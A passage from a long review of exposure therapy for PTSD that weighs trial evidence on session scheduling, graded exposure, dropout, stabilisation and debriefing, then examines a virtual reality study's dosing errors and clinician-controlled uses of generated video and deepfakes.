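If distress does not have to fall during an exposure, leaving at the peak may do less harm than clinicians have feared. Their usual concern is that escape strengthens avoidance. Stanley Rachman and colleagues tested this in the 1980s with small groups of patients who had agoraphobia, a fear of places that would be hard to leave. They asked some patients to stay in a frightening situation until their fear had fallen by half, and allowed others to leave once it reached a high level agreed in advance. Both groups improved by about the same amount. The patients who had left did not become more avoidant, and they reported feeling more in control.

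Paul Emmelkamp had already got good results in the 1970s with a similar method. Patients with agoraphobia walked away from the clinic alone, turned back when they became too anxious, wrote down how long they had been out, and set off again.

These results cast some doubt on the standard advice. The man who leaves the food court with his distress at 80 may still learn from going back. Both groups of patients kept returning to what they feared, as part of a plan they had accepted, and I suspect this mattered more than how frightened they were when they left.

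The experiments were small and studied agoraphobia, not PTSD, so they could easily have missed a modest harm. They also could not show what happens to people who leave and never return, which is easy to do when using a program alone.

### Daily instead of weekly exposure

In *Effect of Prolonged Exposure Therapy Delivered Over 2 Weeks vs 8 Weeks* (2018), a trial with 370 US military personnel, Foa and colleagues compared ten sessions over two weeks with ten over eight weeks. Average PTSD scores at the end of treatment were almost identical, at 18.9 and 18.3, according to *The difference between shorter- versus longer-term psychotherapy for adult mental health disorders*.

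MDedge's *Shortened PTSD therapy still effective in active duty military personnel* also reported that the eight-week course in this trial was not significantly better than present-centred therapy, which deals with current problems instead of the traumatic memory. If exposure added little for these patients, changing its timetable could hardly have made much difference.

*Effect of massed v. standard prolonged exposure therapy on PTSD* (Dell, Sbisa and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison in 12 Australian clinics. The 134 current and former military personnel analysed had ten 90-minute sessions, either within two weeks or once a week. Twelve weeks after starting, about 54% of each group no longer had PTSD. Average improvement differed by less than one point on the CAPS-5, and the confidence interval stayed below the 7-point non-inferiority margin. The weekly group had only just finished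 treatment by then, but *Massed v. standard prolonged exposure therapy for PTSD in military personnel* found that the shorter course was still non-inferior at 12 months.

Patients on the daily schedule were also less likely to drop out after starting treatment (4.8% of those assigned to it, compared with 16.9% of those assigned to weekly sessions). Horton, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pacing in posttraumatic stress disorder therapy*, pooled 84 treatment groups from 66 US trials. They found that patients in prolonged exposure were more likely to finish if they had more than one session a week, but the same was not true of cognitive processing therapy, which concentrates on beliefs about the trauma. Most of these comparisons were between separate trials, so the patients and clinics may have differed in other ways.

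Jamil, Rück and Bragesjö (2026), in *Feasibility of intensive prolonged exposure for PTSD*, tested a much more intensive schedule. At a Stockholm clinic, 33 adults had five consecutive days of treatment, of seven or eight hours each, and three follow-up sessions over the next two months. All but one completed the programme. But some people had declined to be assessed for it because it sounded too demanding, so those who enrolled were probably more willing than most to tolerate the schedule.

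Closely spaced sessions may help because patients have less time between them to avoid the memory. The therapist also sees the patient again within a day, and in Stockholm staff were present for the practice that patients would normally do at home. The low dropout rates therefore come from schedules that increased contact with a therapist as well as exposure to the memory, so they are poor evidence that the same dose would be safe for someone alone.

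The benefit of an intensive course may also appear late. In *Intensive prolonged exposure therapy for chronic PTSD patients following multiple trauma*, 71% of patients responded, and the researchers classed about a quarter of the responders as slow. These patients had not improved by the end of four intensive days, but their symptoms fell sharply during the four weeks of follow-up sessions, so stopping after the first week would have ended their treatment before it worked.

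### Starting with the worst memory

In prolonged exposure, patients work up gradually to the real situations they fear most, but they usually begin imaginal exposure with their worst memory. Buccellato, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Graduated exposure to traumatic events decreases distress during prolonged exposure therapy*, examined a gentler approach using data from a trial in which military personnel and veterans had 15 sessions over three weeks. One group worked only on the worst memory, while the other began with the third-worst and moved up once it no longer caused strong distress.

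Patients who began with their worst memory reached an average peak of 88 on the SUDS. In the graded group, the average peak was 75 for the worst memory and almost the same for the other two.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of grading. The graded programme had seven other changes intended to improve treatment, including help with homework at the clinic and involvement of a spouse or friend. The researchers also excluded 13 patients from the graded group who had too few sessions or did not work through all three memories, but only one from the other group. Some of the 13 may have found the exposures especially hard. Patients who spent every exposure on one memory also had more chances to give it a very high rating than patients who divided their time among three.

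Lower distress did not lead to a clearly better outcome. Completion rates were high in both groups and did not differ significantly. Soon after treatment, 61% of patients who worked only on the worst memory no longer had PTSD, compared with 48% in the graded programme. At six months the figure was about 50% for both. However, MDedge's *Two short-term exposure therapies linked to PTSD reductions* reported that only 57 of the 117 patients assigned to each group were left to analyse. Grading seems to make treatment more bearable, which may be reason enough to use it, but these data don't show that patients need it to recover.

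A study of "overexposure" might seem to show that people can skip the lower steps. In *Improving virtual reality exposure therapy with open access and overexposure* (Macdonald, 2024), 29 pupils aged 13 to 15, visiting Cambridge from China for a summer school, practised a short speech in virtual reality, eventually in a stadium with 10,000 spectators. After a single 30-minute session, each gave the speech in English to a real classroom of 34 people. The number who called themselves anxious public speakers fell from 19 to 6, and the number who said they enjoyed public speaking rose from 10 to 25.

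But Macdonald's procedure was itself graded. The pupils spoke to a virtual audience of 50, then 100, then 10,000. Before each speech they did ten rounds of a breathing exercise, inhaling for a count of four, holding their breath for seven and exhaling for eight. At one count per second, the breathing would take up more than nine minutes of the half hour.

The study had no control group, and the pupils answered yes-or-no questions instead of completing an established anxiety scale. They answered the second set just after speaking to their classmates, so relief at having finished, or the experience of the real speech, could explain much of the change. The platform may still help nervous speakers, but the pupils were practising an ordinary skill with staff nearby, and about a third had not called themselves anxious beforehand, so their results don't show how a trauma survivor would react to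 an extreme scene.

### Dropout and worsening

Horton and colleagues put dropout from prolonged exposure and cognitive processing therapy at about one in five, but rates vary widely between trials. *MDMA-assisted therapy and current treatment options* covers one prolonged exposure trial with a dropout rate of 13.3% and others with rates from 27.3% to 64.3%. Part of this variation comes from how trials define completion. In 11 of the 35 prolonged exposure groups that Horton and colleagues examined, people counted as completers only if they attended every session or finished the course, while in 7 they could attend fewer sessions, in some cases as few as half.

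Some people drop out because exposure is distressing. Buccellato and colleagues cite one study of veterans in which 60% of those who dropped out said treatment was too stressful. In another study they cite, 70% of dropouts left between sessions three and six, around when imaginal exposure begins. Patients who finished treatment in that study tended to see their distress as part of getting better, while those who left saw it as a sign that they were getting worse. The explanation therapists give at the start may therefore help keep people in treatment.

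In Difede and colleagues' trial, people with a history of physical or sexual abuse were more likely to drop out. Among them, 44.1% dropped out of standard imaginal exposure and 32.3% dropped out of the virtual reality version. Many of the trial's dropouts left before their first exposure.

Temporary worsening is fairly common, though most patients do not have a marked increase in PTSD symptoms when imaginal exposure begins. In 2002, Foa and colleagues compared women who began imaginal exposure at the usual point with others who began later. About one in ten had a reliable increase in PTSD symptoms around that time, and about one in five had an increase in anxiety. These women benefited from treatment as much as the others and were no more likely to drop out. In another study, 22% of patients treated with either prolonged exposure or the antidepressant sertraline had temporary rises in depression,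 so such rises are not unique to exposure. They did not lead to significantly worse outcomes.

Lasting worsening appears to be much rarer. Garcia, Colombo Eiff and Perez Placencia conclude in *Si Se Puede* that research has not supported the fear that revisiting a trauma makes symptoms worse. In *Intensive trauma-focused treatment for PTSD and Complex PTSD in a public clinic*, none of the 18 patients had worse PTSD symptoms overall, but a harm affecting one patient in 20 could easily go unseen in a group that small.

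The number of adverse events reported depends heavily on how researchers look for them. Difede and colleagues reported none in 192 people, and Dell and colleagues none in 134. Jamil and colleagues asked their patients about negative effects every day during the intensive week and every week after that. Seventeen of the 33 patients (52%) reported problems such as distress, tiredness, headaches or poor sleep. None of these was serious, but the one patient who left the programme did so on the first day because of worsening symptoms. Some patients in the larger trials probably had headaches or bad nights too, so the reports of no adverse events probably mean that nothing serious enough to record happened.

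### Dissociation and stabilising patients first

Kleindienst and colleagues' link between dissociation and poorer results is an exception. In 2020, Hoeboer and colleagues pooled 21 trials with 1,714 patients and found almost no correlation (0.04) between dissociation before treatment and how much patients benefited. Severe dissociation may still matter for some patients, but the overall evidence does not justify excluding people from exposure just because they score highly on a dissociation questionnaire.

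Many clinicians prefer to begin treating complex PTSD with a stabilisation phase, in which patients learn to manage strong emotions and build safer relationships before facing the trauma. The clinicians interviewed for *Understanding stakeholder views on dialectical behavior therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* had previously avoided trauma work with these patients, mainly because they feared destabilising them and increasing the risk of suicide. They felt able to attempt it within a clearly structured treatment. Both patients and clinicians described the exposure itself as demanding and destabilising.

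The best-known evidence for stabilising patients before exposure comes from a 2010 trial by Marylene Cloitre and colleagues, with 104 women who had PTSD after childhood abuse. Women who learned emotional and social skills before exposure did better than those who had supportive counselling first, and fewer of them dropped out. But no group started exposure immediately, so the trial could not show whether delaying exposure was worthwhile.

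In 2021, Danielle Oprel and colleagues assigned 149 patients who had PTSD related to childhood abuse to standard prolonged exposure, a more intensive version, or skills training followed by exposure. All three groups improved substantially and did not differ significantly by the end. Intensive exposure reduced symptoms faster at first, so for patients like these the main drawback of delaying exposure may be a longer period of illness.

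Jamil and colleagues' results also suggest that many patients with complex PTSD can start treatment at once. Before treatment, 16 of the 24 patients who completed a questionnaire on complex PTSD met the criteria for it. Afterwards, only two of the 14 who completed it again did, but the true improvement may have been smaller because the other patients' results are missing.

The evidence seems to me to favour offering exposure without a compulsory stabilisation phase once a clinician has checked for immediate danger. That check is important because Jamil and colleagues excluded people at acute risk of suicide and people still living with a violent partner, and Dell and colleagues excluded patients at high risk of self-harm. Dell and colleagues did accept patients at low or medium risk, who made up 62.7% of their sample. A patient who can begin without weeks of skills training may still need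 someone to decide whether it is safe to start that day.

### Single-session debriefing

Psychological debriefing usually takes place within days or weeks of a traumatic event. In a single session, survivors go over what happened and how they felt, whether or not they have symptoms. Organisations once offered it routinely in the hope of preventing PTSD.

In 1997, Jonathan Bisson and colleagues tested debriefing with 110 people with burns. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed group met the criteria for PTSD, compared with 9% of controls. The debriefed group happened to have more severe burns and more distress at the start, which may explain part of the gap.

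Richard Mayou, Anke Ehlers and Michael Hobbs followed road accident survivors in a debriefing trial for three years. Among those who had many intrusive memories and much avoidance at the start, people who were debriefed still had symptoms, while those who weren't recovered. In 2006, Marit Sijbrandij and colleagues found no overall harm in a trial with 236 survivors of various traumas. But among people who were highly aroused beforehand, those who went over their emotions in a debriefing had more PTSD symptoms than controls six weeks later.

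Lack of follow-up is a plausible reason that a single debriefing session can do harm. The session can stir up a memory without giving the person another chance to face it, and no therapist checks on them a week later. A single session isn't always harmful, though. *Psychological interventions for adult earthquake-related post-traumatic stress disorder* describes a trial in which earthquake survivors had one session of exposure-based treatment and improved much more than people on a waiting list. The therapists taught the survivors to carry out exposure themselves and so gain a sense of control. The survivors had little further contact with a therapist but could keep practising.

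Giving everyone more sessions soon after the event does not solve the problem either. In a 2009 Cochrane review, Neil Roberts and colleagues found no reason to offer such programmes routinely and warned that they too might harm some people. So when people are treated, and which people, probably matter as well. The earthquake survivors already had PTSD, whereas many people who receive debriefing would have recovered on their own, and going over the event may interfere with that recovery.

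No trial has cleanly separated these explanations. The people who did worst after debriefing tended to be very distressed beforehand. Because only one session was planned, nobody was due to see them again and notice that they were not recovering.

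## Virtual reality for complex PTSD: dosing errors with a therapist in the room

A virtual reality headset surrounds the patient with a computer-generated scene that the therapist can also see, unlike the images a patient pictures in imaginal exposure. The therapist can dim the scene, empty it or move it further away. Designers have mostly built these scenes for groups such as combat veterans. Degenhard, Rukzio and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Trauma Research*, describe an attempt in southern Germany to build them for individual patients with complex PTSD. They recorded their mistakes in unusual detail, and most concerned dose.

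The team treated eleven inpatients, six with childhood trauma and five with military trauma. Two experienced trauma therapists ran the sessions. A developer with no training in psychotherapy built the scenes and often sat in to adjust them. Each patient had three to five virtual reality sessions of 45 to 60 minutes, with 15 to 45 minutes of exposure in each. Before the sessions, patients had learned about PTSD, practised skills such as slow breathing, and set a goal for the therapy.

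There was no control group. MedPath's *Virtual reality technology as an adjuvantTrauma-informed psychotherapy*, a copy of the study's registration, gives a target of ten patients and lists feasibility and acceptance as the main outcomes. The team excluded people who were acutely suicidal or dependent on drugs or alcohol, and people with a schizophrenic or severe mood disorder. They had little earlier work to guide them. Fontaine-Dussault, Hazel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications and outcomes of virtual reality in inpatient psychiatry*, found 37 studies with 1,004 inpatients. A few participants had PTSD, but none of the studies was about it.

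### Changing the dose

Patient and therapist first worked out which place or object might bring back the trauma. The developer then built it, mostly from ready-made models, using written descriptions, sketches or photographs. The team had several ways to make the result easier or harder to face:

| What the team changed | Lower dose | Higher dose |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | An object 60 metres away | The same object close up |
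| Crowd | A few people standing still | More people, walking or running |
| Light | A dim cellar | A brighter one |
| Contents | An empty childhood bedroom | Furniture added piece by piece |
| Surface detail | Plain white or partly hidden objects | Full colours and materials |
| Resemblance | A rescue helicopter | A military helicopter |
| Senses | Sound alone | Sound and picture together |
| Viewpoint | The edge of a crowd | The middle of it |

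The developer could make these changes during the exposure only if the therapist had asked for or approved them. When she was absent, the therapists used simpler programs with preset steps, which were less flexible but made accidents less likely.

A virtual crowd could be far too weak for one patient and too strong for another. Peter, a 42-year-old with military trauma, began on a crowded street with people passing one or two metres away, and showed no measurable reaction. A busy marketplace had no effect either. Robert, a 55-year-old who also had military trauma, began with five people standing 20 metres away in an otherwise empty white space. When there were fifteen people, his skin conductance rose about 324%.

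### Reading skin conductance alongside the patient

Skin conductance rises as the sweat glands become more active, which often happens when a person is emotionally aroused. The team measured it continuously with sensors on the patient's hand. They took a steady rise during the exposure as a sign that the scene was too demanding for the patient, and a return to the earlier level as habituation.

When the sensor reading jumped, the team compared it with what the therapist had seen and what the patient was saying, since a reading may change for reasons unrelated to the trauma, such as the patient feeling cold. The therapists talked with patients throughout. Patients' own reports sometimes disagreed with the sensor, which is one reason the team wanted both.

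The military therapist found it harder to judge patients' expressions and stay emotionally in touch with them when they wore the headset. The sensor partly made up for this, but it could not show what was causing a patient's arousal.

Skin conductance also could not show whether the arousal was useful. Degenhard and colleagues treat a fourfold rise in Robert's skin conductance as a reflection of his progress, and a rise of up to 135% in Marc, another military patient, as a sign that exposure was working. Yet both men were also overwhelmed at some point in the study. A high reading could mean that the patient had finally engaged with the memory or that the dose was too high, and the team needed the patient's words and behaviour to tell which.

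### What went wrong

Peter once asked for a more crowded marketplace. The developer enlarged the area where the software could place new figures, but overlooked that Peter was standing inside it. The change also let figures come closer to him, and one appeared right beside him, causing arousal that nobody had intended.

In one of Robert's sessions, the developer set the crowd's movements incorrectly and the figures began running around. Robert had avoided public places for years because strangers he could not control made him anxious, so this was a much larger dose than anyone had planned, and it was too much for him.

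Degenhard and colleagues describe no technical fix for either error, but they told patients that the work was exploratory and that glitches might occur, which helped patients accept them. Robert had chosen to increase his crowd from five to fifteen, but the sudden change overwhelmed him, so the developer began announcing changes before making them.

Some of the triggers were in the lobby, the default waiting area that a virtual reality system usually shows before the chosen program starts. One lobby had a mountain landscape that reminded John, a military patient, of Afghanistan. Another showed the northern lights, which distressed some patients and brought back good memories for others. The team replaced the lobbies with neutral loading scenes.

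The headset was harder to replace. It reminded both Marc and John of military night-vision equipment, and the team ended John's part in the study because of his reaction. The team now advises therapists to discuss the equipment with patients beforehand. A designer who checked only the exposure scenes would have missed both problems, because John could react before the planned exposure began.

Most worryingly, some patients reacted little during an exposure but strongly several days later. A therapist who raised the dose whenever a patient seemed calm could therefore go too far without knowing it. The therapists could not predict these delayed reactions, so they capped the number of changes they would make to a scene in one session. Degenhard and colleagues do not say what the cap was, but a cap is useful because it applies even when neither the patient nor the sensor shows any sign of trouble.

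Stop rules based on a SUDS score or a sensor reading would not have caught the delayed reactions, because noticing them required someone to be there days later. These patients were living on a hospital ward, where staff could help them if they became overwhelmed after a session.

### The chest and the cellar

Natalie, who was in her early thirties, had grown up in a violent home and suffered repeated sexual abuse. Her parents punished her by locking her in the cellar. She had trouble feeling much emotion about any of this and agreed to enter virtual scenes that might help her feel it.

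Natalie's first scene, a red-brick room like one in a house where she was abused, caused only mild arousal. For the second, the developer reconstructed the cellar from her detailed description, including the washing machine, the shelf of old flower pots and the small, high window. This scene produced little emotion, although Natalie could describe what had happened in the cellar and remembered looking out of the window to escape in her mind. When she had actually climbed out, she was locked in a chest as punishment.

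The developer then placed a wooden chest alone in a white space. Natalie reacted more strongly to it than to anything else, and recovered feelings and memories she had been unable to reach. She explained that in the cellar she could look at something neutral or imagine getting out, but in the white space she had only the chest to focus on. In the cellar, she had been able to avoid the memory while appearing to face it, much as Rothbaum's veteran did when he checked every supermarket aisle.

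The scenes are hard to compare directly because Natalie saw the chest last, after the cellar had already brought up memories connected with it. She might have reacted less if the chest had come first. But simple objects worked for other patients too. Andrea reacted strongly to a standard model of a doll's house. Peter, whom the crowds had left unmoved, reacted to pictures of people who resembled those killed on his missions, each shown with a candle. He apologised to them and felt emotions he had been unable to reach before.

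None of these scenes showed violence. Under a rule that equated graphic detail with dose, the chest would have counted as harmless furniture and the more detailed cellar as the larger exposure. The rule would also have suggested removing detail to make Natalie's scene easier, but the scene became harder for her without the washing machine and the flower pots. Removing detail did lower the dose for other patients. Lydia, who also had childhood trauma, barely responded to her empty childhood bedroom until the developer put the furniture back.

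Detail could still matter a great deal when it matched a patient's memory. While helping to reconstruct her bedroom, Lydia remembered that her teddy bear wore a blue bow tie, and the bear became a focus of the therapy. The virtual bear had an effect only after the developer refined it. The team had not known beforehand which details would matter.

Older research helps explain how an ordinary object can become a trigger. Sündermann, Hauschildt and Ehlers (2013), in *Perceptual processing during trauma, priming and the development of intrusive memories*, showed 51 healthy volunteers upsetting and neutral picture stories. Between the pictures, unrelated objects such as an onion or a spirit level appeared for two seconds. The volunteers were later better at recognising blurred photographs of objects from the upsetting stories than of those from the neutral ones. People who showed more of this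 effect had more unwanted memories of the stories two weeks later, but not three months later.

The effect was moderate, and statistically significant only when the upsetting stories came first. It also fits Lydia's bow tie better than Natalie's chest, which was part of the abuse and had an obvious meaning. But it suggests that something merely present during a trauma may later become unusually easy to notice, and a description of the trauma might not mention it.

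The body also responds to personal meaning when the remembered event almost certainly never happened. According to *Comparison of autonomic reactivity to trauma and nightmare imagery*, people who believe they have had traumatic encounters with aliens react to accounts of those encounters about as strongly as other people react to accounts of real traumas. Laboratory researchers studying PTSD had the same problem with standard material. *A Review of fMRI Affective Processing Paradigms Used in the Neurobiological Study* traces the use of scripts written for each participant to Pitman and colleagues, who argued that showing everyone the same combat material was inadequate.

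Graphic content is still a reasonable guide to what will upset people on average. Sündermann and colleagues' volunteers rated the trauma stories far more unpleasant than the neutral ones and felt more anxious while watching them. But graphic content fails as a guide to choosing the dose for an individual with a particular history.

### Knowing that it isn't real

Designers of virtual reality therapy often try to increase presence, the feeling of being in the scene. Ling, Nefs and colleagues (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Relationship between Self-Reported Presence and Anxiety*, write that presence is usually thought to be what lets people feel anxious in virtual reality, though earlier findings differed on how closely presence and anxiety were related. Degenhard and colleagues expected the scenes with the strongest effects to feel the most real.

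Patients rated their sense of presence in the simulation at an average of 0.09 on a scale from −3 to 3, and often gave lower scores after the sessions with the strongest physical reactions. Peter, Marc and Robert all knew that they were in a simulation. Some patients suspected that a programming fault was making a figure look at them, but still struggled to control their feelings. Peter steadied himself by using the knowledge that the scene was artificial, but that knowledge did not prevent a strong reaction.

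This finding is tentative because the study had only eleven patients, who completed the presence questionnaire only after each session. It agrees with some earlier results. *Height Simulation in a Virtual Reality CAVE System* describes a study in which a room-sized projection system created more presence than a headset for people with a fear of heights, but did not lead to better outcomes. In a trial by Reger and colleagues with active-duty military personnel, summarised in *Virtual reality in treatment of psychological disorders*, virtual reality exposure worked no better than imaginal exposure, although both worked better than a waiting list. A more realistic scene may upset someone more, but there is little reason to assume that it will, or that it will help them more.

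The therapists came to see low presence as an advantage. Patients who stayed aware of the room could answer questions and take in what the therapist told them, which is what Rothbaum means by keeping one foot in the office.

### Patients who set their own dose

The therapists let patients decide when to start, pause and end an exposure, and whether to sit or stand. Some patients felt better when the virtual scene had a door or an alley they could imagine leaving through, even if they never used it. Similarly, Rachman's patients with agoraphobia reported more control when they were allowed to leave.

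Robert also set the level of exposure. His goal was to sit in a café with a bearable amount of stress. He did not want to stand in the middle of a crowd, and said that walking along the edge, where he could watch everyone, was enough. The therapists began asking patients where they would stand in real life, and the developer placed them there. Over five sessions, Robert progressed from seeing a few distant figures to drinking coffee in a virtual café. He later visited a real one and found the stress manageable.

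Marc was working towards taking train journeys, which left him tense and exhausted. He too controlled the dose, but he asked for rapid increases and misjudged their effect on him. He became highly aroused and was tired for days afterwards. The therapist then took back control of the dose.

Robert also took too large a step early on, but he succeeded partly because the developer then warned him before each change. Patients who were allowed to choose their own steps could also reverse them. Marc's case was harder to correct in time because some of the ill effects came after the session, when going back a step could no longer help.

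Degenhard and colleagues conclude that how much control patients have should depend on how well they can judge their own reactions. This is sensible, but they offer no way to assess that ability in advance, and the team learned Marc's limits when it let him exceed them.

Control seems to make people more willing to face what they fear. *Augmenting self-guided virtual-reality exposure therapy for social anxiety with biofeedback* cites evidence for this, and *The Effectiveness of Self-Guided Virtual-Reality Exposure Therapy for Public-Speaking Anxiety* suggests it as one reason that patients can benefit from choosing their own steps. This is a large benefit for someone who would otherwise avoid exposure, but Marc was willing to go further than he could comfortably manage, and giving him more control made it easier to do so.

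### Did the patients improve?

Average scores improved, but PTSD symptoms changed only slightly:

| Questionnaire | Before | After | Score that suggests PTSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTSS-10 (PTSD symptoms) | 19.8 | 18.7 | Above 12.5 |
| IES-R (PTSD symptoms) | 1.45 | 1.16 | Above 0 |
| Borderline Symptom List (0 to 380) | 216 | 179 | Not applicable |

On both measures of PTSD, the average patient still scored above the cut-off after treatment. Borderline symptoms fell more than PTSD symptoms. Some of the changes printed in the results do not match the averages beside them. For example, military patients' average borderline score fell from 206.6 to 177.4, a difference of 29.2, but the printed change is 18.6. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, and what caused it is a separate question.

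The patients were also receiving inpatient trauma therapy, so virtual reality may have contributed little to the changes in their scores. Some of the patients' feedback is more encouraging. Sabrina, whose scene was a corset in a white space, wrote months later that she was coping with daily life and had a new occupation. Patients gave an average of 5.39 out of 7 when asked how likely they were to recommend this kind of exposure. But the developer and both therapists co-wrote the paper, and much of the evidence comes from their own accounts. The researchers did not interview patients after sessions because they feared destabilising them.

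The study is much better evidence of what can go wrong than of how well the treatment works. The figure that appeared beside Peter shows that such an accident can happen, but eleven patients are too small a sample to establish how often it would happen elsewhere, or whether the team's changes prevented further accidents.

### Safety advice

Degenhard and colleagues want a therapist present at every session, preferably one the patient already trusts, because patients in a headset cannot see who is around them. They consider inpatient care particularly important for patients like these. They recommend starting with very little detail, perhaps with no scene at all if the patient is already reacting to the thought of it, and adding more only after finding out which details matter.

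The developer still felt aroused when she returned to her office after recording Peter's baseline, and worried that asking for support would look unprofessional. In Degenhard, Spohrs and colleagues' *Empathy at the Boundary*, she recalls sessions that affected her for hours. The team now also recommends that anyone in this role have preparation beforehand and a discussion with a therapist afterwards.

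They also call for "clear stop rules" but don't propose any, such as a skin conductance reading, distress score or behaviour at which a therapist should end the exposure. Their experience suggests that such rules would be difficult to set, because patients differed so much and some reacted only days later. Limiting how much a scene may change in one session, then checking on the patient over the next few days, would address more of the problems they saw than a single threshold for distress. They do ask for better ways to track delayed reactions.

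The childhood trauma therapist hoped for an AI tool that could create images of a scene while the patient described it, along with a system that monitored the patient's stress. The tool would save a lot of time, since one of Lydia's scenes, a room with brick walls and a blue carpet, took a month to get from the first description to a usable exposure. But the slower process let the developer send the therapists screenshots and early versions to correct before a patient entered the scene. A tool that showed each new image to patient and therapist at the same time would remove that check.

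## Generated video and deepfakes used under a clinician's control

The Ulm team's developer once took a month to build a room, which gave the therapists time to correct early versions before a patient saw them. Generative models produce a picture of a room in seconds or minutes, so clinicians now have to plan that check deliberately. At oVRcome, a New Zealand company, staff inspect every generated scene before a therapist receives it. Dutch psychologists prepare a moving image of a perpetrator's face in advance, then speak for it live. Degenhard and Rietzler propose that patient and therapist generate pictures of a traumatic memory together during the session, which leaves very little time to check them.

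### Scenes checked before the session

oVRcome began with filmed scenes, over 1,000 of them, which patients watch on a smartphone in a cardboard headset. A film crew can't easily supply one patient's particular trigger, least of all a battlefield, so in 2023 the founder, Adam Hutchinson, started experimenting with generated video. The Hemingway Report's *Using GenAI to scale personalised exposure therapy* describes the result in detail. This is essentially the company's own account, since it rests on interviews with Hutchinson, who belongs to the newsletter's membership community.

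A clinician who finds nothing suitable in the library fills in a form describing the trigger, how intense the scene should be and whether it has to match a real place. The clinician can also add photographs. The system produces a preview immediately, and the clinician judges whether it would serve the treatment. Software then combines the request, any photographs and oVRcome's clinical rules into a detailed prompt for a video model, which at the time of the interview was OpenAI's Sora or Google's Veo 3. Staff check the video for quality and safety, then either rework it or release it to the clinician, who can use it in the clinic or have the patient watch it at home. The process takes three to five days.

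Staff can catch many faults without knowing anything about the patient. Hutchinson's examples include a spider that moves like a cat and a shadow that falls in the wrong direction. Some faults affect safety as well as realism. For example, an object that warps in a headset can make the wearer nauseous or confused.

Personal triggers are much harder to check. One veteran explained that a generic night convoy was no use to him. The vehicles had to be in single file, the soldiers had to fire handheld flares out of the back, and the weapon had to be an M4. The company's clinicians had missed some of these details. Hutchinson tells this story to show the value of accuracy, but it also shows the limits of a safety check. People who did not know which details were missing could not have recognised one that happened to match the worst moment of his service.

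Hutchinson still says that data from more than 1,400 clinicians let the company define "exactly what constitutes a safe exposure versus a harmful one". I doubt anyone could do this for patients like Natalie, who reacted most strongly to a plain wooden chest. oVRcome also adds new scenes to the shared library if the clinician consents. Another clinician may then choose a scene by its stated intensity, even though that intensity was set for a different patient.

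In a pilot with the University of Canterbury, generated scenes produced significantly higher distress ratings (SUDS) than filmed ones, and viewers failed to identify nearly half of the generated videos as AI. The pilot does not appear to have been published, and The Hemingway Report omits the number of participants, the size of the difference and how the researchers matched the scenes. oVRcome's two published trials used filmed scenes. Scoop's *University Connects With VR To Help Treat Fears And Phobias* reports that 20 clients at the university's clinic responded very positively to the headset, but Hutchinson said at the time that the company filmed all its content.

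SUDS is a self-rating, so it does not directly measure the "biological response" that The Hemingway Report infers from the result. A higher rating also does not show that patients recover better. If the generated scenes were also more personal, that could explain the difference. For dosing, the finding is mainly a reason for caution, because a therapist who knows how patients react to a filmed lift may unintentionally raise the dose by replacing it with a generated lift of the same stated intensity.

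### Speaking through a perpetrator's face

A deepfake is AI-made video, sound or images that make a real person appear to say or do something they did not. *Initial development of perpetrator confrontation using deepfake technology* (van Minnen, ter Heide and colleagues, 2022) was the first clinical report on using one to confront a perpetrator. It describes two women, Jill and Meg, who had PTSD after repeated sexual abuse when they were young.

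Both patients had already completed an intensive eight-day programme of prolonged exposure and EMDR, a treatment in which the patient recalls the trauma while following a moving stimulus with their eyes. Neither met the criteria for PTSD afterwards, but six months later both still blamed themselves and Meg had relapsed.

Each woman supplied a photograph of the perpetrator and spent some weeks preparing what to say, using a list of questions. She had one 90-minute session over a video call. A clinical psychologist in another room spoke as the perpetrator, in his own voice, while software moved the mouth in the photograph to match. He had a manual of standard replies and instructions to respond with empathy, so that the women would blame themselves less. Another psychologist was available throughout, and the women could interrupt or stop at any time.

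| Measure | Jill, before and after | Meg, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Self-blame | 4.50 → 2.00 | 3.20 → 1.20 |
| Self-forgiveness (6 to 42) | 23 → 29 | 23 → 32 |
| PTSD symptoms (0 to 80) | 11 → 4 | 47 → 16 |
| Sense of power relative to the perpetrator (11 to 110) | 59 → 95 | 52 → 94 |
| Negative emotions (10 to 50) | 21 → 8 | 27 → 18 |

The women completed the first three measures a week before and a week after the session, and the other two immediately before and after it. The changes are large, but there was no comparison group and no later follow-up. Jill's PTSD score was already far below the usual cut-off of 33, so the improvement in PTSD is mostly Meg's. One figure must be wrong, because Jill's final score for negative emotions is below the lowest possible score. Van Minnen's team calls the intervention safe, but two patients are too few to establish that. Two of the six authors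 co-founded the company that developed the technology. The article originally declared no conflict of interest, and *Corrigendum* (van Minnen, ter Heide and colleagues, 2023) corrected this.

Nobody reported SUDS ratings during the sessions or set a level of distress at which to stop. At first Jill trembled, seemed confused and avoided looking at the face. Later she grew angry and told the perpetrator clearly what she thought of him. Meg ended her session by telling him she hoped he would drop dead and slamming the laptop shut. Judged by arousal alone, she stopped near her peak. But she had said what she came to say, and she felt that she had stood up for herself for the first time.

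The words the psychologist spoke as the "perpetrator" were part of the dose. When he told Meg that he felt bad every day, she was furious at what she saw as self-pity. Her anger seems to have helped her, but the same line might have made another patient feel guilty or responsible for him. Jackie June ter Heide, one of the psychologists, has since found that some patients say they do not want an apology, because the real man would never give one. She described this in an article from the American magazine Undark, which 虎嗅网 published in Chinese translation as *当治疗师化身为那个伤害你的人* (2026).

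Therapists can also adjust the face and voice. Theo Gevers, who helped develop the technology, reports in the University of Amsterdam's *Deepfakes with therapeutic effect* (2024) that seeing the perpetrator has the greatest impact and that adding his voice increases it. Keeping the therapist's own voice therefore probably lowers the dose. The face can copy the therapist's movements or repeat a short loop. According to Psychotherapy Networker's *Is Deepfake Therapy Out of Control?* (2025), therapist and patient can return to an ordinary video call at any time, so a distressed patient can quickly see the therapist's face again.

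In all these versions, a person decides what the perpetrator says. The software animates a face that the therapist could have inspected beforehand, so the main risk is that the therapist chooses the wrong words.

### The trial that followed

Ter Heide and colleagues then designed a study of ten patients. Its registration, ARQ Centrum'45's *Restorative Deepfake Intervention Netherlands (REDEFINE)* (2025), specifies participants aged 18 to 27 who have full or partial PTSD after sexual violence and have already had at least eight sessions of trauma-focused treatment. The software turns a photograph of the perpetrator into a repeating nine-second clip in which he has a benevolent expression. One therapist speaks as the perpetrator from another room while a second sits with the patient.

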